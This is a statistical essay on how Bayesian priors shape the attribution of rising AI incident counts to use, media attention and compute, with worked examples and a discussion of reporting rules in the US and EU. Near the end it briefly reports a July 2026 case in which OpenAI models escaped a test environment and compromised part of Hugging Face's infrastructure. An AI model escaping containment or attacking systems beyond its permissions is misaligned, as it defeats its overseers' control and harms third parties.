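An estimate should not be used as a prior if it comes from the same trends the regression will fit. Dividing the log growth of Trout and colleagues' incident index by the log growth of their use index gives 0.45. This is close to the road-safety figures, but the two should not be treated as confirming each other, because 0.45 is only the ratio of two trends. Using it as a prior in a regression on those trends would count the same data twice and make the posterior look more certain without any new information.

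A similar problem arises when the same quantity appears on both sides of a regression. Elvik and Bjørnskau left out four studies partly because they related injuries per kilometre to kilometres travelled per inhabitant. Overestimating the distance lowers the first ratio and raises the second, so measurement error alone creates apparent safety in numbers. A regression of AI incidents per message on the number of messages would have the same fault.

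Using these rules, an analyst might set the following priors for a regression on all three covariates. The numbers are illustrative and rest partly on judgement.

| Elasticity | Centre | Standard deviation | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use (β_N) | 0.8 | 0.3 | Counting argument, with some weight on road crashes |
| Compute, direct effect (β_C) | 0 | 0.4 | Fewer errors but more capable misuse, sign unknown |
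| Media attention (β_M) | 0.5 | 0.3 | Search model, with drug reports as a check |

Suppose the counting argument gives a prior centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3. Averaging this with the road-safety prior, weighted by inverse variance, gives a mean of 0.83 and a standard deviation of 0.24. The table keeps the wider standard deviation of 0.3 because the counting prior's spread was a guess.

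### An elasticity fixed at 1 for deepfakes

The deepfake model of Abraham and colleagues assumes that the counting argument holds exactly. They added up the stars, or user bookmarks, given to the eight main open-source deepfake tools on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and halved each star's weight every 24 months. Their negative binomial regression of monthly incidents includes this index as an offset, along with search interest in deepfakes and a curved time trend. The offset fixes the elasticity at exactly 1, which is equivalent to a prior at 1 with a standard deviation of zero.

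Stars are a weak measure of use. Someone can star a tool and never run it, and people who make deepfakes through a website or app leave no star. News of an incident may also lead programmers to look up the tool and star it, so incidents could be causing some of the stars.

The scaling also changes what the elasticity means. Abraham and colleagues scaled the index to run from 10 to 100, so its highest value is ten times its lowest, however much the weighted number of stars grew. If that number grew 100-fold, an elasticity of 1 for the index corresponds to an average elasticity of 0.5 for the weighted number of stars.

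The time trend then absorbs much of any error in the offset. Suppose log use grows by g a year, the true elasticity is β_N, and risk grows by τ a year for other reasons. A model that fixes the elasticity at 1 will estimate the yearly trend as

τ + (β_N − 1) × g

The model can therefore fit the counts well even with the wrong elasticity, but its time trend then doesn't measure the change in risk. If g is 0.2 and β_N is 0.5, the model understates the yearly growth in risk by 0.1.

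A related problem is that exposure cancels out of Abraham and colleagues' measure of excess risk. They define the measure as the logarithm of observed incidents per unit of exposure minus the logarithm of predicted incidents per unit of exposure, which equals the logarithm of observed over predicted incidents. From February to September 2025, there were 13.2 incidents a month, the most in any period, yet the measure was close to its long-run average. They interpret this as a return to the usual rate per unit of tool availability, though they allow that the exposure index may simply have grown faster than incidents. But the prediction includes a rising time trend, so the result shows only that there were about as many incidents as the fitted model predicted.

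Their checks varied how fast stars lose weight but always kept the elasticity at 1. The lasting rise in risk appeared in every check, but its date varied. It was March 2022 in the main analysis and September 2021 in the check that used the same 24-month half-life.

The model estimates the coefficient for search interest instead of fixing it. A rise of one standard deviation is associated with 1.88 times as many incidents (95% interval 0.85 to 4.2), which corresponds to an elasticity of about 1.0 (−0.3 to 2.3) at the average level of interest. The p-value of 0.121 is probably too high, because the researchers set the allowance for clustering well above the best-fitting value. They did this because a better fit left too little pattern in the residuals for the next step of their analysis. Scaling the standard error to the observed variation would lower the p-value to about 0.025, before any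 correction for dependence between months.

Even if this estimate were precise, it could not serve as a prior for a regression on the AIID's yearly totals. Those totals include the 296 deepfake incidents, so the same incidents would be counted twice.

### A prior on what a classifier misses

A 2026 analysis of security risks shows the effect of using a prior in place of a missing measurement. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community of software security specialists, ranks the top ten risks for applications built on language models. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) compared the expert vote behind the ranking with 6,639 incidents, 6,297 from software vulnerability databases and 342 from AIAAIC.

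Three language models sorted the incidents into 20 categories. To correct for their mistakes, the analysis uses each category's precision, the share of incidents placed there that belong there, and its recall, the share of incidents belonging there that the models found. In simplified form,

corrected count = incidents found × precision / recall

The researchers had no measurement of precision for the AIAAIC incidents and gave it a Beta(1, 1) prior, which treats every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely. They also had no measurement of recall for these incidents in 16 of the 20 categories, but there they used a Beta(1, 101) prior, which has a mean of about 1%. This is a strong assumption, although they call it conservative, because it is equivalent to starting from the flat prior, checking 100 incidents that belong in the category, and finding that the models missed every one.

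Under this prior, recall has a 90% interval from 0.05% to 2.9%. If the models found ten incidents and all were correct, dividing by recall would give a corrected count with a median of about 1,460 and a 90% interval from 340 to 19,700. The mean would be infinite because the prior allows values of recall too close to zero.

The choice may have influenced the comparison with the experts. Misinformation ranked second by incidents but thirteenth in the experts' vote, and its incident rank depends heavily on the AIAAIC cases. Agreement between the two rankings was weak, with a κ of 0.20 and a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. The blended ranking gives the vote a fixed weight of 75%. If the vote had been used as a prior, its weight would have depended on how precise the incident data were for each risk.

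Recall in this model is a property of the classifier and does not account for incidents that never reached a database, so the 1% is not an estimate of the reporting probability p. An analyst could still put a similar prior on p, and its effect on attribution would depend on how p enters the model. If p has one unknown value for all years, it cancels out of every growth rate, so even a prior this wide does not affect attribution. If a separate value is drawn for each year from Beta(1, 101), the ratio between two years' values is typically uncertain by a factor of six, enough to obscure the whole rise from 149 to 362 incidents. Attribution therefore requires a prior on how much p changes from one year to the next, which cannot be derived from evidence about the level of p.

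## What priors can and cannot settle when covariates rise together

When use and media attention both grow steadily, an analyst can estimate only their combined effect from the incident count, even with a well-founded prior on each elasticity. The posterior divides that effect according to how sure the analyst was of each prior, and the incident data cannot correct the division.

### One equation for two elasticities

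Leave compute aside for the moment and suppose that only use and media attention affect the count. If log use grows by g_N a year and log media attention by g_M, the logarithm of the expected count grows by

g_R = β_N g_N + β_M g_M

The use index compiled by Trout and colleagues gives a g_N of 1.479. No comparable series exists for media attention, so take an assumed g_M of 0.5, or about 65% a year. The AIID count grew by 0.444 a year between 2023 and 2025, which gives

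0.444 = 1.479 β_N + 0.5 β_M

This equation holds with an elasticity of 0.30 for use and zero for media attention, or with zero for use and 0.89 for media attention. From any solution, raising β_N by 0.1 and lowering β_M by 0.30 leaves the expected count the same in every year. Another year of steady growth only gives the same equation again, and a larger database only makes the left-hand side more precise.

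Social scientists have the same difficulty when they try to separate the effects of age, period and birth cohort. Birth year is the survey year minus age, so trends in the three can cancel exactly. *Thoughts on new statistical procedures for age-period-cohort analyses* (2009) gives an example of three such trends in US party identification, including a steady drift towards the Democrats over time and a tendency for each generation to be more Republican than the last. Together the trends have no effect on observable data, so an analyst can reject them only by judging them politically implausible.

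### How the update divides the growth

A prior does produce a single answer. Let m be the list of prior means, V the matrix of prior variances and covariances, g the list of growth rates, y the observed growth and s the standard deviation of chance variation in y. If all the distributions are normal,

posterior mean = m + Vg(y − g′m) / (g′Vg + s²)

Here g′m means multiplying each growth rate by its prior mean and adding the results. Suppose that both prior means are 1, so that doubling either use or media attention doubles the count. The analyst sets the prior standard deviation at 0.2 for use and 0.3 for media attention, and s at 0.1, about twice what Poisson variation alone would give. These values are illustrations. The calculation then goes as follows:

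1. The priors imply growth of 1.479 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.979.
2. Observed growth is 0.444, so the gap is −1.535.
3. The variance of growth under the priors, including chance, is 0.2² × 1.479² + 0.3² × 0.5² + 0.1² = 0.120.
4. The elasticity of use changes by −1.535 × (0.2² × 1.479) / 0.120 = −0.76, and that of media attention by −1.535 × (0.3² × 0.5) / 0.120 = −0.58.

The next table gives the results, along with those for the same means and swapped standard deviations.

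| | Prior SD 0.2 for use, 0.3 for media | Prior SD 0.3 for use, 0.2 for media |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of use (95% interval) | 0.24 (0.04 to 0.45) | 0.06 (−0.12 to 0.24) |
| Elasticity of media attention (95% interval) | 0.42 (−0.11 to 0.95) | 0.86 (0.48 to 1.24) |
| Fitted growth | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Share of fitted growth from use | 63% | 17% |

The first analyst would attribute most of the rise to wider use, and the second would attribute most of it to publicity. They have the same three incident counts and the same best guess about each elasticity, and differ only in which guess they trust more.

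To fit the data, the total has to fall from 1.979 to near 0.444. The formula divides that correction among the covariates in proportion to each one's prior variance times the square of its growth rate, so an elasticity moves further when the analyst is less sure of it. Use absorbs 80% of the correction under the first priors and 95% under the second.

The incident data do not change what the analyst believes about some combinations of the elasticities. With the first set of priors, 0.76β_N − β_M has a mean of −0.24 and a standard deviation of 0.34 both before and after the analyst looks at the incidents.

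Better incident data would not bring the two analysts together. With an unlimited number of incidents, s would fall to zero and they would disagree more than before, with use's share of the growth at 58% under the first priors and 4% under the second. The econometricians Christiane Baumeister and James Hamilton established the general result for a kind of economic model in which the data narrow the answer only to a set of values. *Nonlinear fiscal multiplier controlling for policy and economic regimes* (2026) summarises their result as showing that the posterior within that set is proportional to the prior even with an infinite sample. For AI incidents, the set is the line of elasticities that satisfy the growth equation.

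The analysts do learn something about the separate elasticities. Both began with a best guess of 1 for the elasticity of use and ended well below it. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) explains that data can shift beliefs about a quantity they do not identify, because the prior connects it to one they do. Here the data lower the estimated total, and the priors link that total to the separate elasticities, so those estimates fall too. An analyst therefore cannot avoid relying on informative priors by making both priors flat. Every pair of elasticities along an infinite line would then be equally credible, and no valid posterior would exist. Software may still print an estimate, though *The Bayesian Way* lists failure to converge and very wide posteriors as signs of the problem.

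### Priors that look neutral

An analyst who wants to favour neither cause might give both elasticities the same standard deviation, say 0.25. With means of 1, the posterior elasticities are 0.13 for use and 0.70 for media attention. Use takes 90% of the correction because it grew faster, so equal standard deviations favour media attention.

Many analysts rescale covariates before fitting a model. If this analyst rescales both so that they grow by 1 a year, keeps the same prior means for their effects and gives each rescaled coefficient a standard deviation of 0.25, the correction splits evenly between the two effects. The elasticities become 0.52 for use and −0.42 for media attention. The sign of the media effect has reversed, implying that more coverage leads to fewer reported incidents. *Thoughts on new statistical procedures* notes that changing a model's parameters while keeping the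 form of the prior can change the model.

Matsumoto (2023), in *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis*, measured how much such choices matter when the true effects are known. He fitted three models to each of 13 artificial datasets with different combinations of rising, falling and flat trends in age, period and cohort. The two models whose priors pull every effect towards zero recovered the true effects well in only 4 of the 13 cases. The third, whose prior pulls each effect towards its neighbour's, did so in 10. When the models failed, they usually flattened the cohort trend.

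The cause was the number of groups, and nobody had decided to favour period over cohort. Ten age groups observed in ten periods produce 19 birth cohorts, so if the prior standard deviations are equal, the first two models penalise a slope across cohorts 6.9 times as heavily as the same slope across periods. In the third model the ratio is 2.

The score of 10 out of 13 is also too encouraging. In the artificial data, all the factors with a trend, and only those, had short-term ups and downs, so the models could use the ups and downs to assign the trend to factors. Doing the same for AI incidents would assume that whatever causes the yearly fluctuations also causes the long rise. But a burst of media coverage could easily explain an unusual year without explaining the growth since 2022.

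### When the priors and the count disagree

The worked example's expected growth is far higher than the growth recorded, which is a more basic fault than the arbitrary split. Log growth of 1.979 a year is a sevenfold increase each year, which would have taken the AIID from 149 incidents in 2023 to about 7,800 in 2025, but it recorded 362. Under the first set of priors, growth this far from the expected figure has a probability of about 1 in 100,000.

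Statisticians call this prior–data conflict. According to *Weakly informative priors and prior-data conflict checking for likelihood-free inference* (2022), it occurs when the prior puts all its weight in the tails of the likelihood, on values that fit the data badly. The update formula still returns an estimate in such cases. Here it is a compromise of 0.57, which neither the priors nor the counts support, and the interval for the elasticity of use is narrow enough to look reassuring.

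An analyst should therefore ask what could have kept the count so low. The gap of 1.535 a year has at least three possible sources, and each would have to be very large to account for it alone:

- Risk per use could have fallen by 78% a year, through better models, safeguards or more experienced users.
- The reporting probability could have been 78% lower each year than rising media attention would imply.
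- The use index could overstate the growth in the kinds of use that lead to incidents. With both elasticities at 1, relevant use would have had to shrink by about 5% a year.

ChatGPT's users roughly tripled in a year, so it is not credible that use shrank, and mismeasured use cannot fully explain the conflict. A single odd series in the index does not explain it either. Trout and colleagues recalculated the index leaving out each series in turn, and its growth over the two years ranged from 15-fold without Gemini's users to 34-fold without ChatGPT's. Even 15-fold growth leaves a gap of 1.41.

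A mixture is more plausible. Risk per use could have halved each year, reporting could have fallen 30% short each year, and relevant use could have grown 2.7-fold a year instead of 4.4-fold. These changes add up to −1.535, but many other combinations give the same total.

There is some reason to expect reporting to fall. Trout and colleagues point out that companies have reputational reasons to keep AI failures quiet, so the average reporting probability would fall if a growing share of use took place inside companies. Williams and Scurrell call the published counts "severe underestimates", citing commercial reasons not to report and the high thresholds in reporting laws. But under-reporting explains the conflict only to the extent that it has worsened.

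Which explanation is right matters a good deal for policy. Abraham and colleagues reserve their most alarming phase, rapid expansion, for incidents that increase faster than deployment. Recorded incidents did not increase faster than deployment, and the true number would have grown faster than the use index only if the probability of an incident being reported had fallen by more than 64% a year.

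The conflict test cannot choose between these explanations, because a wrong prior and a missing cause would produce the same conflict. *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* (2025) describes a refinement by Evans and Moshonov, who argued that a check of the prior should use only a summary that holds all the data's information about the unknown quantities. Other features of the data can then be used to test the rest of the model. In this example, the growth rate is that summary, and no other data remain for testing the rest of the model.

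### A conflict that disappears into compute

The priors suggested earlier for a regression on all three covariates are more cautious, with means of 0.8 for use, 0.5 for media attention and 0 for the direct effect of compute. Without compute, they imply growth of 1.43 and give the observed 0.444 a probability of about 4%, which is a mild warning.

Adding compute to the model removes the warning. The log of training compute grows by 1.609 a year, and its elasticity has the widest prior, with a standard deviation of 0.4, so the priors allow a much wider range of growth and the probability rises to 22%. The posterior elasticities are 0.60 for use, 0.43 for media attention and −0.40 for compute. At these values, doubling compute would cut reported incidents by 24% if use and media attention stayed the same. The posterior probability that compute's effect is negative is 95%.

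The elasticity for compute moved furthest because compute grew fastest and had the widest prior, so the result is not evidence that larger models are safer. The analyst began with no view on the sign, and the data cannot separate the effect of compute from that of anything else that grows steadily. The invented café chain also grew fivefold a year, so putting it in the model in place of compute, with the same prior, would give a 95% probability that cafés reduce AI incidents.

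This attribution is false even though the priors are reasonable and based on mechanisms. The error lies in the list of covariates, which omits something that held the count down. Compute's coefficient, the most flexible in the model, absorbed that effect.

### Adding a free time trend

The obvious repair is a term for causes outside the model:

g_R = τ + β_N g_N + β_M g_M

As before, τ is the yearly growth in incidents from everything else. In the example with two covariates and the first set of priors, if τ has a prior centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, its posterior is −1.37, equivalent to a 75% fall each year. The elasticities are almost unchanged, at 0.92 for use and 0.94 for media attention, with standard deviations of 0.19 and 0.30. If the prior on τ has a standard deviation of 10, both elasticities round to 1.00.

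The trend has absorbed nearly the whole gap because it has the loosest prior. This protects the elasticities from causes the analyst left out, but it also means the incident counts provide almost no information about the elasticities. The trend estimate of −1.37 combines falling risk per use, falling reporting and any error in the use index, so it does not measure an improvement in safety.

Shares of growth also can't be read as parts of a whole when the model includes a trend and the fitted trend is negative. Use adds 1.36 a year to the logarithm of the count, media attention adds 0.47, and the trend subtracts 1.37. Use therefore accounts for about 300% of the fitted growth, compared with 63% or 17% in the models without a trend.

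*Identifiability and Falsifiability* (2023) describes analysts stuck between a base model that is implausibly simple and an expanded one that identifies the quantity of interest too weakly for strong conclusions. It proves that when prior information has little structure, expanding a model can force a choice between poorly identified quantities and large uncertainty about the distribution of the data. A prior that links the unknowns can sometimes avoid this choice, even if it is vague about each one.

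For example, an analyst may know little about either elasticity but have good evidence that the elasticity for use is twice that for media attention. If the model has no time trend, the growth equation then has a single solution, 0.26 for use and 0.13 for media attention, and use accounts for 86% of the growth. The evidence for the ratio would have to come from a source other than the AIID count. If the model includes a free trend, even an exact ratio would not determine the two elasticities.

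### Where priors protect an attribution

A prior can keep an analyst from reporting an implausible estimate. Regressing growth in incidents on growth in OpenAI's data-centre capacity, using one version of the AIID counts, gave an elasticity of −4.9 with a standard error of about 3. Combining that estimate with a prior centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.4 gives −0.09. The posterior standard deviation is still 0.40, so the analyst has learned almost nothing from the regression.

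A model with several candidate causes, and priors that don't overstate what is known, also shows more of the uncertainty. The Poisson regression on the café chain alone gave an interval of 0.22 to 0.33. In the worked example, the interval for media attention runs from −0.11 to 0.95. That is too wide to help a regulator much, but it better describes how much we can learn from three counts.

Priors with definite values can also expose a conflict. Under a flat prior on a single elasticity, an estimate of 0.30 for use would not have looked surprising. The counting argument puts that elasticity near 1 if risk and reporting stay constant, so an estimate of 0.30 means that one of them probably changed.

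None of this makes up for a cause left out of the model. Suppose both elasticities are 1, as the priors assumed, and safeguards unrelated to use or publicity cut risk per use by 78% a year. Without a time trend, the analyst estimates the elasticity for use at 0.24, with an interval of 0.04 to 0.45. The prior was right, and updating on the data moved the estimate away from the true value. A much tighter prior would have kept the estimate closer to 1, but only by giving the data very little weight.

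### Priors cannot repair the wrong dynamics

A model can include the right causes and still misrepresent how they work over time. Katz, Medina and Weiss (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Priors in the Bayesian Dirichlet Auto-Regressive Moving Average Model*, tested whether a well-chosen prior helps then. They simulated 50 datasets of 100 time steps, each tracking six shares of a total. The shares depended on their values one and two steps earlier and on the previous step's random shock. They then fitted three models, one correctly specified, one with too many lags and one with too few, each with five priors.

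The model with too few lags left out the second lag and the shock. Its 95% intervals for the remaining lag coefficients contained the true value only 65% to 71% of the time, depending on the prior. With the correct model, the intervals for the same coefficients contained the true value between 80% and 98% of the time.

Priors did help when the model had unnecessary lags. Under an ordinary normal prior, the typical error on the coefficients for those lags was between 0.11 and 0.14. The horseshoe prior, which pulls most coefficients close to zero and lets a few stay large, reduced it to about 0.02. The choice of shrinkage prior still mattered, because the intervals under one of the others contained the true first-lag coefficients only 65% of the time.

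The forecast error of the model with too few lags was only about 3% to 4% higher than that of the correct model, so a predictive score such as WAIC might not reveal the missing lags. Katz and colleagues used general-purpose priors, mostly centred on zero, so their simulations do not test priors derived from mechanisms. The same problem applies to those priors, however, because a prior on one coefficient contains no information about a term that the model lacks.

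For AI incidents, the most likely fault of this kind is leaving out a delay. Suppose that incidents respond to use a year later, with an elasticity of 0.3. While use grows steadily, a model without the delay still gives the right elasticity, because last year's growth equals this year's. If growth in use then slows sharply, that year is the only one that could separate the effect of use from other causes. But incidents keep rising at the old rate for another year, which in the model without the delay counts as evidence that use has no effect.

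Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Seth Flaxman and colleagues faced a similar problem when they estimated how European governments' measures had changed the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. Their model let that number change only when a government announced a new measure. In the UK several measures came in quick succession, so the deaths data were not enough to separate their effects. A prior that favoured a few large changes over many small ones determined how the model divided the fall among the measures, and the researchers concluded that the number fell below 1 only after full lockdown.

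Wood (2021), in *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, kept their epidemic model but let the reproduction number follow a smooth curve. When he fitted this version to English hospital deaths, it showed fatal infections already declining before the lockdown of 24 March 2020. He stresses that lockdown may still have reduced transmission further. The comparison shows that the estimated effect of lockdown depended heavily on how the model allowed the reproduction number to change. It does not prove that his version is right, since smoothness is also an assumption.

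### Checking what the prior is doing

The easiest check is to draw elasticities from the priors before fitting the model, compute the incident counts they imply and see whether those counts are believable. In the worked example this takes one multiplication, and the analyst would have seen the problem at once from the forecast of 7,800 incidents for 2025.

Deciding what to do after a conflict appears is harder. *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) accepts replacing a prior when the conflict leads to correcting faulty data behind the prior. It also discusses preparing a series of progressively weaker priors in advance and moving through them until the conflict disappears. When covariates trend together, this can remove the conflict without fixing the model. Doubling both standard deviations in the example raises the probability of the observed growth from 1 in 100,000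 to about 2%, and multiplying them by 2.5 raises it to 7%. But the share attributed to use only moves from 63% to 59%, and the model still lacks whatever kept the count down.

Varying the priors shows how much the answer depends on them. Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021) automate this in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* by raising the prior to a power α. For a normal prior, this divides the standard deviation by √α, so an α of 0.5 weakens the prior and an α of 2 strengthens it. Their software reweights the existing posterior draws instead of refitting the model. It also scales the likelihood in the same way. If the posterior responds to changes in the prior but not in the likelihood, the data are probably uninformative. If it responds to both, the two may conflict.

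By default, the method scales all the priors together, which would miss the main problem here. The table shows the results of applying the method to the first set of priors in the worked example.

| Change to the priors | Elasticity of use | Elasticity of media attention | Share of fitted growth from use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 0.42 | 63% |
| Both stronger (α = 2) | 0.30 | 0.47 | 66% |
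| Both weaker (α = 0.5) | 0.21 | 0.40 | 61% |
| Only media weaker (α = 0.5) | 0.36 | 0.03 | 97% |

If the analyst scaled both priors together, the share of growth attributed to use would look stable at 61% to 66%, because the split depends on the ratio of the two prior variances, which scaling both does not change. Weakening only the prior on media attention raises that share to 97%. Kallioinen and colleagues allow for scaling priors selectively, and caution that a check that finds no sensitivity does not rule out sensitivity to other changes. They also advise against adjusting priors until the diagnostic warnings stop. An analyst of AI incidents should vary each prior separately, including its mean, and publish the whole range of attributions.

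The most demanding check is to simulate data with known elasticities and see whether the model recovers them. Each row of the next table produces growth of about 0.444 a year, the same rate as the AIID count.

| True elasticity of use | True elasticity of media attention | True share from use | Estimated share, first priors | Estimated share, swapped priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 100% | 63% | 17% |
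| 0.15 | 0.44 | 50% | 63% | 17% |
| 0 | 0.89 | 0% | 63% | 17% |

The estimates are the same in every row because the data are the same. No amount of simulation with steady growth would improve them.

If the analyst draws the true values for such a test from the model's own priors, the 95% intervals will contain the truth 95% of the time by construction, however little the data contribute. A useful test includes true values that are unlikely under the priors and causes that the model omits.

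Wood tested his own method on a simulated epidemic in which infections doubled every three days until lockdown and then dropped at once to a fifth of their peak, the least favourable case for a smooth curve. Infections peaked the day before lockdown, but his method put the peak two or three days before it. He also tried adding a sudden drop at lockdown to the model. This version estimated a large drop even from simulated data that had none, and did so again when he moved the drop to a different date.

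## Finding data that separate the explanations

To separate the effects of use, risk per use and reporting, an analyst needs data in which one of them changed while the others stayed the same or changed by a known amount. The yearly world total contains no such change, but more detailed data may, because adoption grew rapidly at different times in different countries, governments changed reporting rules on known dates, and some products went offline suddenly.

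### Comparing countries, sectors or developers

A panel follows several units, such as countries, over the same years. The model for unit i in year t is

log E[R_it] = a_i + τ_t + β log N_it

The constant a_i absorbs lasting differences between units, such as a language that few editors read. The year effect τ_t now takes a separate value each year instead of growing at a steady rate, and it absorbs whatever all units share that year, such as worldwide media interest in AI, an extra editor at the database or the size of the largest training run. It also absorbs the invented café chain, which cannot explain why incidents grew faster in one country than in another.

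In an invented example, two countries each have 50 reported incidents. A year later, use has quadrupled in the first and doubled in the second, and incidents have risen to 160 (3.2-fold) and 100 (2-fold). The first country's growth factor is twice the second's for use and 1.6 times the second's for incidents, so the elasticity β is log 1.6 / log 2, or about 0.68. In the second country, doubled use accounts for 1.6-fold growth in incidents. The remaining growth, 2 / 1.6 = 1.25-fold, is common to both countries.

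Even if the counts vary only by chance, the 95% interval for β runs from 0.01 to 1.35. With ten independent pairs of countries showing the same pattern, it would run from 0.47 to 0.89. Adding years narrows the interval much less than adding countries if use grows at a steady rate in each country, because each year then repeats the same differences in growth. For the same reason, a panel of five steadily growing developers has in effect five data points, regardless of how many years it covers.

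This design isolates the effect of N, but β also includes any change in risk or reporting that comes with growth in use, such as greater press attention to large firms. If each doubling of a developer's users makes journalists 15% more likely to pick up one of its failures, a true elasticity of 1 will be estimated as 1.2. Controlling for the number of articles about each developer's products and finances would remove some of this bias. The shared growth of 1.25 still combines λ and p, which the panel cannot separate.

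A country panel cannot estimate the effect of training compute, because people in most countries use the same models and the year effects therefore absorb it. Compute does vary between developers, but those with the most compute also tend to have the most users and the most coverage.

The missing data are yearly figures for AI use by country or developer, and incidents that editors can assign to a country or developer. Often no one can tell which tool made a deepfake. For AI agents, GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends more reliable ways to trace an action to the agent behind it. Companies haven't yet published enough figures to form a panel either. Trout and colleagues found only one report from Anthropic under the EU's Digital Services Act, and none from OpenAI with data for 2023. Uneven searching is another problem,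 because a batch of entries like the AIID's about Kosovo would look like a sudden rise in risk there.

### Changes in reporting rules

A new reporting rule changes p on a known date. To estimate by how much, an analyst compares incidents that the rule covers with similar ones that it does not. These counts are invented:

| | Year before | Year after | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule changed | 40 | 80 | 2.0 |
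| Rule did not change | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |

If the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate, the rule multiplied reports by 2.0 / 1.5, or 1.33. On a log scale, that accounts for 42% of the first group's growth. But the counts are small. Allowing for chance alone, the 95% interval for the multiplier runs from 0.67 to 2.6, so the rule may have had no effect.

The assumption that the groups would have grown alike often fails because legislators tend to regulate whatever is growing fastest. If reports in the first group would have grown 1.8-fold anyway, the rule's effect is only 2.0 / 1.8, or 1.11. Data from earlier years can show whether the groups grew at similar rates before the rule. A rule may also make companies more careful, in which case the estimate combines a higher p with a lower λ.

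#### US crash reports

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) loosened its crash-reporting order in June 2025. The order covers automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and brakes but needs an attentive human driver. Before the change, companies had to report every crash in which an automated driving system had been in use within the previous 30 seconds.

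NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June, kept that duty for the more serious crashes, which are those that kill someone, send someone to hospital, set off an air bag, involve a vehicle being towed away, or involve a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user being hit. Companies must report a less serious crash if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Below that amount, they must report it only in certain circumstances, such as when no other vehicle was involved or, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026), when the automated vehicle struck something rather than being struck. The crashes that no longer have to be reported are therefore mainly minor ones in which someone else hit the automated vehicle.

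NHTSA no longer requires a report of a Level 2 vehicle crash solely because a vehicle was towed away. It also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash, which lowers the number of reports but should not affect a count of crashes.

NHTSA expects about 5,425 reports of automated-vehicle crashes a year under the new order, and 3,704 for Level 2 vehicles, but does not compare these with counts under the old one. It estimates that the paperwork has fallen by 39%, from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208. This does not show how much p changed, because much of the saving comes from dropping routine updates and duplicate reports.

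Serious crashes were reportable under both versions, so they can serve as the comparison group. NHTSA's estimates imply 2,615 lesser crashes and 2,810 serious ones, a ratio of 0.93. If the ratio in the older files were 1.4 (an invented figure), the reporting of lesser crashes would have fallen by about a third, assuming the true mix of lesser and serious crashes stayed the same.

Several problems with the data could spoil the comparison. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that companies sometimes confused the two kinds of system in earlier reports. The rule changed in mid-June, but the public files give only the month of each crash. A crash from May may also be in the new files if the company reported it late. Reporting can also improve without a new rule. Makers of Level 2 vehicles may hear of a crash only if the owner contacts them, while makers whose cars transmit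 data automatically learn of many more.

The comparison would isolate a change in p, but a crash rate cannot be calculated from the files because they lack N. Companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive.

#### California and the EU

California's SB 53 gives AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law exempts these reports from the state's public records act (text on Counsel Stack, a legal database). California's Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised totals each year, and the first are due on 1 January 2027, according to its schedule of required reports.

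There are no official counts to compare yet, and the first will have no earlier year to compare with. The totals will cover incidents the office has reviewed since its last report, so they may not match the year the incidents happened. Without names, editors cannot check which incidents the AIID already has. The law could produce an official count without changing the AIID's count.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) reports that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Rules that start at different times in different states would normally be ideal for this design, but the same few developers serve all three states, and a company that has set up a reporting process for one will probably use it for the others. Smaller models might be a better comparison group, because SB 53 encourages but does not require reports about them. However, they also differ in compute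 and use, so their incidents might have grown at a different rate even without the law.

The European Commission's draft guidance, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), describes two duties to report serious incidents. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk report to the EU's AI Office, while a separate article covers high-risk systems. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for one group and to 2028 for others, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. A useful series of incident reports on high-risk systems is therefore years away.

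The same amendment changes who receives reports. According to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, the AI Office will supervise systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and will receive serious-incident reports. Anyone who counts only reports to national authorities could mistake this transfer for a fall in incidents.

Because legal thresholds differ, the same event can add to a European count of AI incidents but not to a Californian one. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California decided that this did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) says that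 the event was reportable in the EU and that OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office.

Companies may also leave incidents unreported when it is unclear whether they have to report them. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* from September 2026 quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming that OpenAI had filed no formal report on an incident known as RubyGems. The AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the AI Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be before a company must report it. If companies gradually settle on a stricter reading, p will rise over several years, with no single date for an analyst to use.

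GovAI wants mandatory reporting to include near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. If governments adopt this, analysts will need to know which reports would have qualified under the old rules, so registers should record the reason each incident was reportable.

Aviation shows that reporting can become nearly complete. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft were reported to the US Federal Aviation Administration. The agency's air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports in its database. Adding a source that then supplies 7% of reports would raise the count by 7 / 93, or 7.5%, with no change in the number of collisions. Where p is already 91%, better reporting can raise the count by at most another 10%, so a larger rise must have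 another cause.

### Launches, outages and withdrawals

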